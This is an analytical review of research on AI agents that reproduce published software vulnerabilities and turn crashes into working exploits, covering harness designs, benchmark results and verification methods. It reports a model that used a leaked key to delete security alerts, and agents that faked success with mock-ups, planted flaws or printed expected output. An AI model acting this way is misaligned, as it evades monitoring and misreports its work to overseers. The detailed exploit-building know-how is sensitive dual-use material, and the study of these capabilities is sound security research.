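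The value of a description first rises and then falls as models improve. The nine weaker models in the 2024 experiment exploited nothing even with descriptions. GPT-4 gained a great deal because it could carry out simple web attacks but was bad at finding the flaws. A model that can do both gains little from a description. On ordinary web flaws, the description accounted for nearly all of GPT-4's success in 2024, but for the models of 2026 it can make a difference on at most about one flaw in ten.

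It is unclear how far this extends to harder software. Astra scored only 39.0% on recent V8 flaws, even with the patch, the source code and a description. For flaws like these, most of the difficulty seems to lie in building the exploit after the agent knows what is wrong. A description might still help a great deal, but no matching score without one is available for comparison. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, tests the building step directly.

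### What the sandbox leaves out

Sandbox success rates also probably understate how much an advisory helps an attacker against a live defender. Nobody monitors a *CVE-Bench* application, so failed attempts go unnoticed. Real defenders can look for large numbers of attempts, which is partly why OpenAI prefers single-attempt scores. An advisory tells the attacker which flaw to target, so the attacker should need fewer attempts.

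One of OpenAI's simulated networks has alarms and temporarily locks the agent out if it sets off too many. GPT-5.3-Codex failed this scenario. On early runs it set off the alarms, found a key that OpenAI had left in a log file by mistake, used it to enter the alert system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI removed this route, the model kept trying similar things without success.

Benchmarks also remove much of the uncertainty about the target. *CVE-Bench* gives agents the application's address and, for the login goal, the administrator's username. The vulnerable version is always installed, whereas a real organisation may have already patched the software or put it behind another system that blocks the attack. Even OpenAI's simulated networks contain fewer irrelevant details than a network that people have used for years, which makes the right path easier to spot.

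Success rates are much lower on more realistic targets. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security lab Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of the lab's medium and hard short exercises at least once, but only 19 of 197 challenges in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra later solved 86 of 226, including attacks on browsers and mobile phones through previously unknown flaws, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

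## Agents that rebuild published vulnerabilities

In tests like *CVE-Bench*, the vulnerable program is already running when the agent starts. Someone who starts from a new CVE entry has to find the vulnerable version, get it running, and figure out from a few sentences how to trigger the flaw. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier team that spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws, or about ten hours each.

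Ullah and colleagues built CVE-GENIE, a system of agents that reproduces published vulnerabilities from start to finish. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a second system, Cve2PoC, in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*. It focuses on writing the trigger for a flaw and on what to do when the trigger fails. Both teams call their results "exploits", but many only trigger a flaw, for instance by crashing a library, and would not give an attacker control of anything.

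### How CVE-GENIE divides the work

CVE-GENIE works in four stages:

1. Gathering information. An ordinary program downloads the last vulnerable version of the source code and collects the CVE description, the patch and any advisory. A language model condenses these into a summary for the other agents.
2. Rebuilding the software. One agent explores the project's files and writes a plan, which lists the services the software needs and how a finished installation should behave. This agent can read files but can't run anything. Another agent carries out the plan.
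3. Producing a trigger. An agent adapts the published proof of concept if there is one. Otherwise it studies the code and experiments.
4. Checking the result. An agent writes a test program that runs the trigger and looks for its effect. For a flaw that let anyone delete data from a web application, the test put a record in the database, ran the attack and checked whether the record had gone.

In the last three stages, a "critic" agent reads the log of the work and can send it back with comments.

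The job is divided mainly because a large project and the output of every command soon exceed one model's context window. The summary gives the agents a compact shared memory, and their tools show them at most 300 lines of a file at a time. The separate planning step also catches bad installation instructions. One project's guide gave the wrong locations for essential settings files, and agents that went straight to installation kept missing the error.

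### Getting the old software to run

Ullah and colleagues tried CVE-GENIE on 841 CVEs from June 2024 to May 2025, all newer than the models' training data and in software with public source code. It reproduced 428 (51%) in up to three runs, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.44. No public proof of concept existed for 231 of the 428, so the system did more than rerun existing exploit code.

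The agents reproduced 73% of the flaws in software libraries, 45% of those in web applications and only 18% (6 of 34) of those in desktop programs. A library often installs with one command, while a web application may need a database, user accounts and several settings. The agents also had no way to use a graphical interface.

*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) breaks down most of CVE-GENIE's 413 failures: 110 in setup, 198 from running out of time or money, and 52 from other technical errors. About four-fifths of the 198 ran out of money. Ullah and colleagues found that in roughly 41% of those cases the agent had got stuck building the software, and in the rest on triggering the flaw. Counting the setup failures, building therefore accounts for about 175 of the 413. CVE-GENIE failed on every flaw in Discourse, a forum program, because the installation guide was on an external site that the agents couldn't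 open, so they spent their budget searching the code instead.

Building also depended the most on luck. In one run, an agent broke its own environment by changing a system setting, but a fresh attempt succeeded.

Shaikh's own system, FORGE, writes a small application around the vulnerable package and attacks that instead of rebuilding the original product. On 603 CVEs from the same collection, it triggered 67.8% at $1.50 each. In 179 of its 194 failures, the agents couldn't produce a working application to attack. When they could, they triggered the flaw 96.5% of the time. That rate makes triggering flaws look easier than it is, because Shaikh left out memory flaws in C and C++, and FORGE deliberately builds applications that expose errors and leave room for an attack to succeed. A success shows that the package is flawed, but an attacker might not be able to reach the flaw in a real product.

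### Filling gaps in the description

Ullah and colleagues tested how much the documents mattered by withholding some of the information on 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE had reproduced reliably. It still reproduced 11 without the advisory and its proof of concept, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the CVE description. The three results are too close to rank the documents by importance. The losses would probably be larger on typical flaws, since these 15 were easy cases.

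A crash in a Python library shows how the agents compensated for missing information. Without the advisory, they looked at the patch and found a test, very similar to the published proof of concept, that the developers had added to check that the flaw stayed fixed. A patch can therefore reveal how to trigger a flaw as well as where it is. Lee and Brumley (2026) note in *ExploitBench* that many patches to Chrome's V8 engine also include such tests. With only the description, the agents had to read the library's code and guess what kind of input would reach the flaw. They succeeded on the second run, at a total cost of $4.50, compared with $0.67 when they had the patch.

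### Changing the code or changing the plan

CVE-GENIE's critic agents usually got small faults fixed in one round. They helped much less when the agent under review had taken the wrong approach entirely. If it had given up on the real software and built a mock-up, five rounds of criticism didn't get it to return to the real software.

Liu and colleagues think this is a general weakness of agents that work in a single loop. When an attempt fails, the agent edits the code and tries again, even if the idea behind the attack can't work. It may also abandon a good idea because of a typing error. Cve2PoC tries to separate the two kinds of failure, using three modules:

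- The planner extracts the type of flaw and the likely route of attack from the description, searches the source code for matching places, and writes a plan that includes what success should look like.
- The executor turns the plan into code, runs it and checks the result.
- The refiner gives each attempt one score for whether the code ran properly and another for how close the attack came to the flaw.

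If the code is at fault, the refiner has it repaired or rewritten under the same plan. If the approach seems wrong, or repeated repairs make no progress, the refiner sends the task back to the planner for a new plan. The system allows three rounds of planning and five of repair, with ten minutes per CVE. It keeps a short record of each attempt and retrieves only the latest records and those with similar errors, so the model does not have to reread the whole history.

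Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a flaw in a JavaScript package that took five attempts to reproduce. The first reached the flaw but didn't produce the intended effect, and the refiner scored the approach 8 out of 10 and requested an adjustment. The second couldn't load the package, so the system rewrote the code. The next two failed and led to new plans, and the fifth worked after the system switched to a ready-made environment. The recovery was useful, but the approach had been sound from the start. Its score fell from 8 to 0 because the package wouldn't load, so the refiner could not reliably distinguish a bad plan from a broken test copy.

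Cve2PoC reproduced 82.9% of the 387 flaws in SecBench.js, which covers JavaScript packages, and 54.3% of the 230 flaws in PatchEval, which covers Go, JavaScript and Python software. It beat CAI, an open-source security agent and the best of three rival systems, by 11.3 and 20.4 percentage points respectively. All the systems used the same open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the margins come from the harness. CAI did better on one type of flaw, in which an attacker reads files outside the permitted folder (71.2% against 46.2% for Cve2PoC).

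These rates aren't comparable with CVE-GENIE's 51%. PatchEval supplies ready-made containers, and the SecBench.js packages are simple to install, so Cve2PoC largely avoided having to build environments, a step where CVE-GENIE often failed. The SecBench.js flaws are also old and have public exploits, some of which the model may have memorized.

Removing the planner lowered Cve2PoC's score on SecBench.js by 29.2 points, more than any other change. Without the planner, its failures also shifted from bugs in the code to wrong ideas about the attack. Removing the refiner lowered the score by 23.2 points. These results are good evidence for planning before writing code, but weaker evidence for having two loops, because removing the refiner also removed the memory of past attempts, which accounted for 10.8 points by itself. The researchers didn't test a single loop that kept the memory.

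### Checking for faked success

An agent told to reproduce a flaw can take shortcuts. Ullah and colleagues saw agents build a mock-up of the software or add a vulnerability to the code themselves. An early test program for the Python library accepted any output containing the name of the expected error, so a script could pass by printing that name. After the critic objected, the agent wrote a test that confirmed the library's version and checked that the error came from the library's own code. However, the critics also rejected some valid reproductions.

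Cve2PoC's checks look weaker. The system checks whether the code ran without errors, then searches the output for a success message or other evidence, and asks a language model to judge unclear cases. But the agent's own code prints the success message. Liu and colleagues write that a valid trigger must fail on the patched version, but the three checks they describe don't include that test.

CyberGym, the benchmark used in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), requires the agent's input to crash the vulnerable version and leave the patched one running. Before its final submission, the agent can submit trial inputs and use the resulting crash reports to improve them. Testing for crashes works well for memory errors, but many web flaws don't cause a crash.

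In *NICE*, Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026) make their agents prove success with a fixed set of checks, such as whether a user has gained administrator rights, instead of letting them invent their own. The researchers reviewed 12 of the agents' successes by hand and found them all genuine.

### How much comes from the harness

Ullah and colleagues also gave the whole job to a single agent. It reproduced none of the 15 flaws they tested, and they concluded that models couldn't do the work without an elaborate harness. But the comparison was biased against the single agent. The researchers had picked flaws that the full system always reproduced, so any change could only lower the score. The single agent also had no critic, and it had 100 tool calls in total, while each of CVE-GENIE's agents had 60.

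The conclusion also became outdated quickly. In 2026 Nguyen and colleagues used OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, with an inexpensive DeepSeek model to reproduce 60 of 110 CVEs from the same collection, at $0.73 each. These cases were easier because they all ran on Linux and had a public proof of concept, and the agent could consult 23 worked examples. Even so, a single general-purpose agent did most of the work that CVE-GENIE had divided among many agents.

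With the strongest models, very simple harnesses are enough for much harder work. Lee and Brumley gave nine models a command line, basic file tools and an automatic grader, and asked them to exploit the 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 18 of them to run its own code. GPT-5.5 did this with none of them, and with only one when it used Codex, OpenAI's own harness, which cut the cost per run from $51 to $10. Coaching messages during the run helped GPT-5.5 reach an intermediate stage on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. The choice of model mattered far more than the harness. Anthropic used a similarly plain harness for its Firefox tests, with a shell, a text editor and no internet access.

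Even with a plain harness, the model didn't do everything. Lee and Brumley handled building and verification by supplying working copies of V8 and a grader that was hard to fool. The model took over planning, reading errors and deciding when to drop a failed approach.

For weaker models, the harness still makes a big difference. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on all 40 *CVE-Bench* flaws with three harnesses and the same eight-hour limit:

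| Harness for GLM-5.2 | No description | With description |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 50% | 85% |
| OpenCode | 65% | 87.5% |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit | 97.5% | 100% |

DoGNAVY-Exploit splits an attack into stages, gives the agents expert advice for each stage, and tries up to three routes at once, with a shared memory of what has worked and failed. Giving GLM-5.2 a description raised its score by 35 points in the simple loop but by only 2.5 with DoGNAVY-Exploit, because the harness had already made up for most of the model's weakness at searching. Part of the harness's gain must come from running several agents in parallel, which uses more computing power in the same eight hours.

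Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the harness on 40 harder tasks, this time with the newer GLM-5.3. Together with the other two teams' results, this shows how much each system depended on its parts:

| System and test | Complete system | Part removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE, 15 flaws | 15 | Summary of the documents | 9 |
| | | Planning before setup | 13 |
| | | Feedback loops | 5 |
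| | | Critics of the checks | 8 |
| Cve2PoC, 387 flaws | 82.9% | Planner | 53.7% |
| | | Refiner | 59.7% |
| | | Memory index | 72.1% |
| | | Language model as judge | 75.2% |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit, 40 tasks | 30 | Stages | 24 |
| | | Expert knowledge | 24 |
| | | Parallel attempts | 18 |
| | | Shared memory | 28 |

The 40 tasks came from *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents start with a trigger and have to build an exploit. On the full set of 869 tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness, GLM-5.2 solved 39 and GLM-5.3 solved 130. With DoGNAVY-Exploit they solved 79 and 157, even though Wang and colleagues ran only 225 and 485 of the tasks, respectively, which their own experts had selected. DoGNAVY-Exploit therefore at least doubled the older model's total, but switching to the newer model with Claude Code more than tripled it. DoGNAVY-Exploit seems to have helped the newer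 model less, though the different selections of tasks make this uncertain.

Anthropic's researchers say something similar about their own results in Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*. They say that models could probably have produced N-day exploits for some time, given a good enough harness, but that models can now produce more of them, faster.

### Uses for defenders and attackers

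Ullah and colleagues built CVE-GENIE for defenders. A working copy of a flaw lets them test whether a scanner finds it and whether a patch removes it. It can also help train security staff or show how an attack appears in monitoring software. FORGE uses recordings of its own attacks to write detection rules. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people who report flaws could attach an automatic reproduction so that maintainers can check the report quickly. Lee and Brumley propose using agents to decide which patches are urgent, with priority given to flaws that an agent can turn into full control.

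Attackers can use the same systems. Ullah and colleagues accept this, but they published CVE-GENIE's code, its exploits and the agents' logs because they expect the benefits to outweigh the risk. As a precaution, they included only flaws with a public patch, which they say prevents attackers from using the collection against real systems. That claim is too strong, given the patch gap. The precaution also covers only the published collection, and anyone can run the code on a newly published CVE.

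Reproducing a simple web flaw helps an attacker more than reproducing a memory error, where a crash is only the first step toward a working exploit. *ExploitGym* adds that skilled attackers could finish an exploit that an agent had only partly built, and calls for wider discussion of safeguards.

Harnesses for open-weight models strengthen the objection. Wang and colleagues wanted to improve these models partly because commercial ones are expensive and may refuse legitimate security research. But a harness that helps researchers get around those refusals also helps attackers get around them.

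## ExploitGym and the step from crash to exploit

Many of the "exploits" that CVE-GENIE and similar systems produced only crashed a program. A crash can take a service offline, but it doesn't let anyone read files or run commands. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark from May 2026, gives the agent an input that triggers a flaw, and the agent has to turn it into an attack that runs code.

### Why a crash is not yet an attack

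The excess data in Larkfile's malformed picture overwrites neighbouring memory, and the program crashes when it later reads nonsense there. The attacker has damaged the program's memory but can't control what the damage does.

To run commands, the attacker must control where the data goes and what it replaces, and keep the program running long enough to act on it. The attacker usually builds primitives first, which are reusable abilities such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address, then uses them to take over what the program does next. Some flaws never yield a useful primitive, for instance because the excess data only reaches memory that nothing important depends on.

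Modern protections make each stage harder. Operating systems load programs at random addresses, so an attacker who can write anywhere still has to find out where to write. Some programs keep a secret value beside important data and stop if an overwrite has changed it. Chrome's V8 engine has a sandbox that confines damaged objects to one region of memory. With these protections, an attack that would otherwise work often just causes another crash.

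### CyberGym stops at the crash

In 2025, the largest benchmark of agents on real flaws, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), tested only whether they could cause a crash. It contains 1,507 memory flaws from 188 open-source projects, taken from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs many random inputs. In the main test, an agent gets the unpatched source code and a short description of the flaw and has to reproduce the crash.

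GPT-5 had the best result in 2025, scoring 22.0% on 300 of the tasks with high reasoning effort and 7.7% with minimal reasoning. An agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws without a description, about 9% with one, and more when it also got the patch and the location of the crash. Agents had the most trouble with long inputs. Two-thirds of the flaws had a known trigger longer than 100 bytes, and the agents tested reproduced only about 10% of those.

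These scores are now far out of date. According to *ExploitGym*, leading models were doing well on many benchmarks of this kind by May 2026. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has agents find, trigger and patch 920 flaws, but it doesn't require an exploit either.

### How ExploitGym works

The ExploitGym benchmark has 898 tasks: 520 involve flaws in ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 involve flaws in V8, and 193 involve flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Researchers at four universities and institutes designed it. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped run some of the experiments.

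For each task, the agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept that triggers it. ExploitGym withholds the patch by default. The agent attacks a separate running copy of the program and can reset it after a crash.

Each target holds a secret text that the agent can read only by running code with rights it shouldn't have, so submitting the secret proves that it did so. A judge, itself an agent, then reads the record of the run and decides whether the attack used the intended flaw. The researchers tested two judges on 58 runs they had labelled by hand. GPT-5.5's verdicts matched all 58 labels and Claude Opus 4.6's matched 56. In both errors, Claude accepted attacks that had used an unrelated flaw. Anthropic ran the tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with only the Claude judge, so the success counts for those two models may be slightly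 too high.

### Results in May 2026

The agents had one two-hour attempt at each task, with the companies' safeguards switched off. The researchers first ran every task with the software's protections off, then repeated the successful ones with the protections on.

| Model | All (898) | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | Still successful with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
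| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 21% of both the ordinary program tasks and the V8 tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 14% and 15% respectively. ExploitGym concludes that V8 is substantially harder than ordinary programs, but the counts of solved tasks give that impression partly because there are fewer V8 tasks. The V8 flaws may be easier to exploit than average, since some came from human bug reports, and agents did better on those than on flaws from automated testing. The kernel does look harder, with success rates of 6% for Mythos Preview and 11% for GPT-5.5.

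If the researchers had counted exploits of any flaw, the two leading models would have been closer, with 226 tasks solved by Mythos Preview and 210 by GPT-5.5. Often the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In rarer cases it decided that the given flaw was useless and searched the program for another. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but these successes don't show that an agent can exploit a particular published vulnerability.

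Low scores didn't always come from lack of skill. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, mainly because it often concluded that a flaw couldn't be exploited and stopped early. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even with the external filters off. More time helped some models a great deal. In six-hour runs, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

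The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters on. The filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent acted, and the rest got no further than exploring. The agent used the standard prompt, though, so the test doesn't show how well the filters would work against someone trying to bypass them.

### With protections on

Protections stopped most of the attacks. Mythos Preview still solved 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved without them, or 5% of the whole benchmark, and GPT-5.5 still solved 21 of 120. Mythos Preview still solved 17 of the 38 V8 tasks it had solved before, but only 25 of the 107 tasks on ordinary programs. These counts are probably a little low because the researchers didn't retry tasks that an agent had failed the first time.

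One V8 task shows how much work it can take to turn a trigger into an exploit. The five-line proof of concept crashed only a special version of V8 that developers use for testing, and produced a harmless error message on the normal version. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying mistake, found another way to trigger it that did corrupt memory, and built on that to run its own code. The flaw became known after the model's knowledge cutoff. With the protections back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer exploit it.

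### Measuring partial progress

If a benchmark records only success or failure, an agent that stopped at a crash gets the same score as one that almost finished. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley therefore check for 16 achievements, grouped into five levels, on each of the 41 V8 flaws, with V8's protections on. The agent gets the patch but no triggering input, so its starting point is much closer to an advisory than an ExploitGym agent's is.

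The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage at least once in three runs. It splits the top level, control of the program, into its two achievements.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive outside the sandbox | Redirected the program | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
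| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the benchmark had counted crashes, GPT-5.5 would have scored about three-quarters as high as Mythos Preview. The weakest models mostly got stuck after triggering the flaw, and the middle group got stuck at the sandbox. They usually had rounds left when they stopped, so more rounds alone probably wouldn't have helped them.

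Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no boundary inside the ladder, but this is true only for the 21 flaws on which it got past the sandbox. On 14 others, it built a primitive but got no further.

A run with Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average. Three runs on each of 41 flaws would cost roughly $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw the model exploited. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws.

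Lee and Brumley criticise other benchmarks for counting a crash as success, or for using small test programs and switching off protections. These are fair criticisms of what the results show, although ExploitGym does report results with protections on. Lee and Brumley also say that ExploitGym relies on a language model to judge success, but they omit that the agent must first capture a secret.

### Crashes and primitives in kernels

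In September 2026, Jang, Lee and colleagues measured the gap between crash and exploit on 25 Linux and 20 Windows tasks in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*. Each task requires one specific primitive, such as writing a given value to a given kernel address, rather than a complete takeover. A separate program checks the kernel's memory to see whether the agent succeeded.

The researchers ran each task with and without a proof of concept. In both cases the agent had the description and the patch. The strongest results on the Linux tasks were:

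| Model and harness | Crashed the kernel or triggered a memory error, no proof of concept | Built the primitive, no proof of concept | Built the primitive, proof of concept supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 21 | 14 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 15 | 7 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 17 | 3 | 6 |

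GPT-5.4 triggered more of the flaws than Sonnet 4.6 but built fewer primitives, so ranking the two by crashes would put them in the wrong order. These results come from single runs, however. When Jang and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.4 test five times with proofs of concept, it solved 8 to 13 tasks per run and 21 different tasks across the five runs. Results also depended on the harness. With a proof of concept, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode.

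Windows results were much lower. Opus 4.6 solved one of 20 tasks without a proof of concept and eight with one. The Windows tasks all required the same demanding primitive and came without source code, so the lower results don't show that Windows itself is harder to attack.

In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 exploited only one of 193 kernel flaws. A complete exploit needs more than one primitive. Automated testing found many of ExploitGym's kernel flaws, and there is no evidence that anyone could exploit them. Jang and colleagues selected publicly known flaws, some of which had published exploits that the models may have seen in training.

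### Scores since May

ExploitGym soon became a regular test at OpenAI and Anthropic. What OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident occurred during an ExploitGym evaluation in July 2026. In September, OpenAI reported scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards off. The best score in May had been 17.5%, although differences in time limits and harnesses may account for some of the rise.

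Anthropic's models differ more in exploiting vulnerabilities than in finding them. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as better than earlier Opus models at finding vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Mythos 5.1, released in September, was well ahead of Opus 5 on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench, according to its system card. In November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 had improved further at finding vulnerabilities.

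ExploitBench's original 41 flaws no longer separate the best models. Sol scored 78.5% on them and Astra scored 100%. But Astra scored 39.0% on newer V8 flaws, so models still have much room to improve at the underlying task.

In May, all the models together had solved 239 ExploitGym tasks, or 27%, including the six-hour runs. Astra has since passed that total alone. Models could still score higher, but nobody knows how much higher, because the researchers don't have a working exploit for every task and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. A score of 42.4% could therefore be closer to the maximum than it looks.

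CyberGym seems to be going out of use as a test of the strongest models. Anthropic included it in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 but not among the five tests it listed for Opus 5.

### Starting from an advisory

An ExploitGym agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw, which most readers of an advisory don't have. The kernel study gives an idea of how much such an input helps, since a proof of concept raised the overall success rate across all the models and both operating systems from 7.5% to 22.8%.

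Multiplying an agent's chance of triggering a flaw by its chance of exploiting a flaw when given the trigger can overestimate its success from an advisory. For Opus 4.6 on the Linux tasks, the product is 84% × 92%, or about 77%, but its actual success rate without a proof of concept was 56%. It built primitives from only two-thirds of the flaws it had triggered by itself. The supplied inputs probably helped with more than triggering the flaw, for example by showing how to arrange the kernel's memory, and the agent didn't have to spend some of its limited actions finding a trigger. Multiplying a CyberGym score by an ExploitGym score would probably overestimate success for the same reasons.

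Other features of ExploitGym make its scores understate what an attacker could do. The agent doesn't get the patch, which an attacker often has, and it gets only one timed attempt. Many of the flaws came from automated testing and may be of little use to anyone. Companies write advisories mainly for flaws they consider serious, and agents would probably exploit a larger share of those.

Astra's 39.0% on recent V8 flaws is more informative than its 42.4% on ExploitGym about whether an agent can go from a patch to running code, because the agent started without a trigger and the flaws were too new for it to have memorised. But the result covers only one program, whose source code is public, and ExploitBench runs V8 outside the browser, so an attacker would still have to escape Chrome's other protections. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real systems, the model left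 most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and completed none in the hardest group.

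## Claude models and patches for Firefox and Windows, 2026

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues published a test in which the agents started from a patch and had to find the trigger themselves, unlike in ExploitGym. It used 18 patches for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, built eight working exploits from each set.

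### Firefox

All 18 Firefox flaws were in SpiderMonkey, the engine that runs JavaScript in web pages. Attacks on browsers most often start in the JavaScript engine. Mozilla released the fixes in Firefox 148 on 24 February and Firefox 149 on 24 March.

The agent received the code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and two copies of the engine, one from before the fix and one from after it, both with built-in checks for memory errors. It had no advisory and no internet access. The researchers also removed the test that Mozilla's developers had added to check the fix. An attacker who had that test would have an easier job, because such tests can almost reveal the trigger, as one did for CVE-GENIE's agents.

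Each of six models made three attempts to trigger each of 18 flaws, with a limit of three million tokens per attempt. An attempt succeeded only if it crashed the unpatched version and not the patched one. Opus 4.5 triggered 2 of the flaws, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and Mythos Preview triggered 14.

To measure reliability, the researchers then gave the three best models 50 attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. For 50 successes in 50 attempts, the Wilson interval for the true success rate has a lower bound of about 93%, so an attacker would rarely need a second attempt on those seven flaws.

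For the exploit stage, the researchers put a random secret in a file on the computer. JavaScript running in the engine normally can't open such files. An exploit had to read the secret on the unpatched copy of the engine and fail to read it on the patched copy. Each attempt started from the model's fastest trigger for that flaw and had another three million tokens.

Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. The other models exploited none. Mythos Preview exploited 57% of the flaws it had triggered, and Opus 4.8 exploited 18%. The gap between eight exploits and two suggests that Mythos Preview is better at exploiting flaws, but there were too few flaws to be sure. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

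### Windows

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so the agent had to work from the compiled files from before and after each patch. The researchers gave it a readable reconstruction of the old version, a function-by-function comparison of the two versions, the function names Microsoft publishes, and the advisory. The reported times exclude the roughly two hours it took to prepare the reconstructions and comparisons for all the files.

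The function names help, and many makers of closed-source software don't publish them. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had agents look for unknown flaws in Windows, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer without the names.

All 21 flaws became public in January or February 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Each allowed local privilege escalation, in which someone who can already run programs as an ordinary user takes full control of the machine. The researchers chose this kind of flaw because they could easily check whether an attack had gained the rights of SYSTEM, the most powerful Windows account.

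The agent worked against a running copy of Windows Server 2025 that the researchers had configured to crash as soon as a memory error occurred. Kim and colleagues used a similar setting in some of their tests. Such a setting places pieces of memory next to areas that no program may touch, so that an overrun causes an immediate crash instead of silently corrupting other memory. An attacker can configure a test machine the same way, but a victim's machine usually won't crash as readily.

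Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each triggered 13 of the 21 flaws, Opus 4.8 triggered 15, and Mythos Preview triggered 18. Triggering those 18 cost about $2,200 in usage fees, or roughly $120 each. Mythos Preview also gained full control through eight of the flaws, which cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

No other model gained full control. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts. It could read and write kernel memory and got around the random placement of the kernel in memory, but it couldn't combine these steps to gain full control. A result of eight to zero would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so it is much harder to attribute to luck than the Firefox result.

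### Guards against cheating

An agent can appear to take over a machine without exploiting anything, for instance by replacing the command that reports which account is in use. To rule this out, the researchers recompiled the agent's code and ran it as an ordinary user on a machine the agent had never touched. They checked the account before and after the attack, and added a random value to each check so that the agent couldn't print the expected answer in advance.

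A language model then read the record of the run and the attack code, and ran the attack again. It looked for tampering and confirmed that the attack used the assigned flaw and relied on nothing beyond documented administrator settings. Checking which flaw was used matters because an agent can succeed through a different one. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured the secret on 210 tasks but used the intended flaw on only 120 of them.

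These checks are much stricter than Cve2PoC's search for a success message. The language model is the weakest part of them because Xiao and colleagues, unlike the ExploitGym researchers, published no error rate for it.

### Exploit times and update schedules

Mythos Preview's first Firefox trigger took about 12 minutes. Thirteen of the 14 triggers took no more than 40 minutes, and the last took about three hours. Its first exploit took just under an hour, including the time to find the trigger, and the slowest of the eight exploits took about 12 hours. On Windows, the first crash took 31 minutes and all 18 came within six hours. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) gives 5.7 hours for the longest Windows exploit. Axios may have confused this with the time for the crashes, since the two figures are so close.

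The Firefox times are for the fastest of three attempts, and the researchers timed each flaw separately. An attacker who didn't know which of the 18 patches would lead to exploits would have to run three agents on each patch, or 54 at once, to get all eight Firefox exploits in 12 hours. This costs no more than running the agents one after another, but the attacker needs enough access to the model to run them all at once.

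The change that Mythos Preview turned into an exploit within an hour was in Mozilla's public source code for 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. Even if the exploit had taken 12 hours, an attacker who started on the day of the change could have had it working for nearly all of that time, while ordinary users had no update to install.

This comparison is a reconstruction, because the researchers used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. They also picked out the security fixes for the agent, whereas an attacker watching Mozilla's code would first have to find them among all the other changes.

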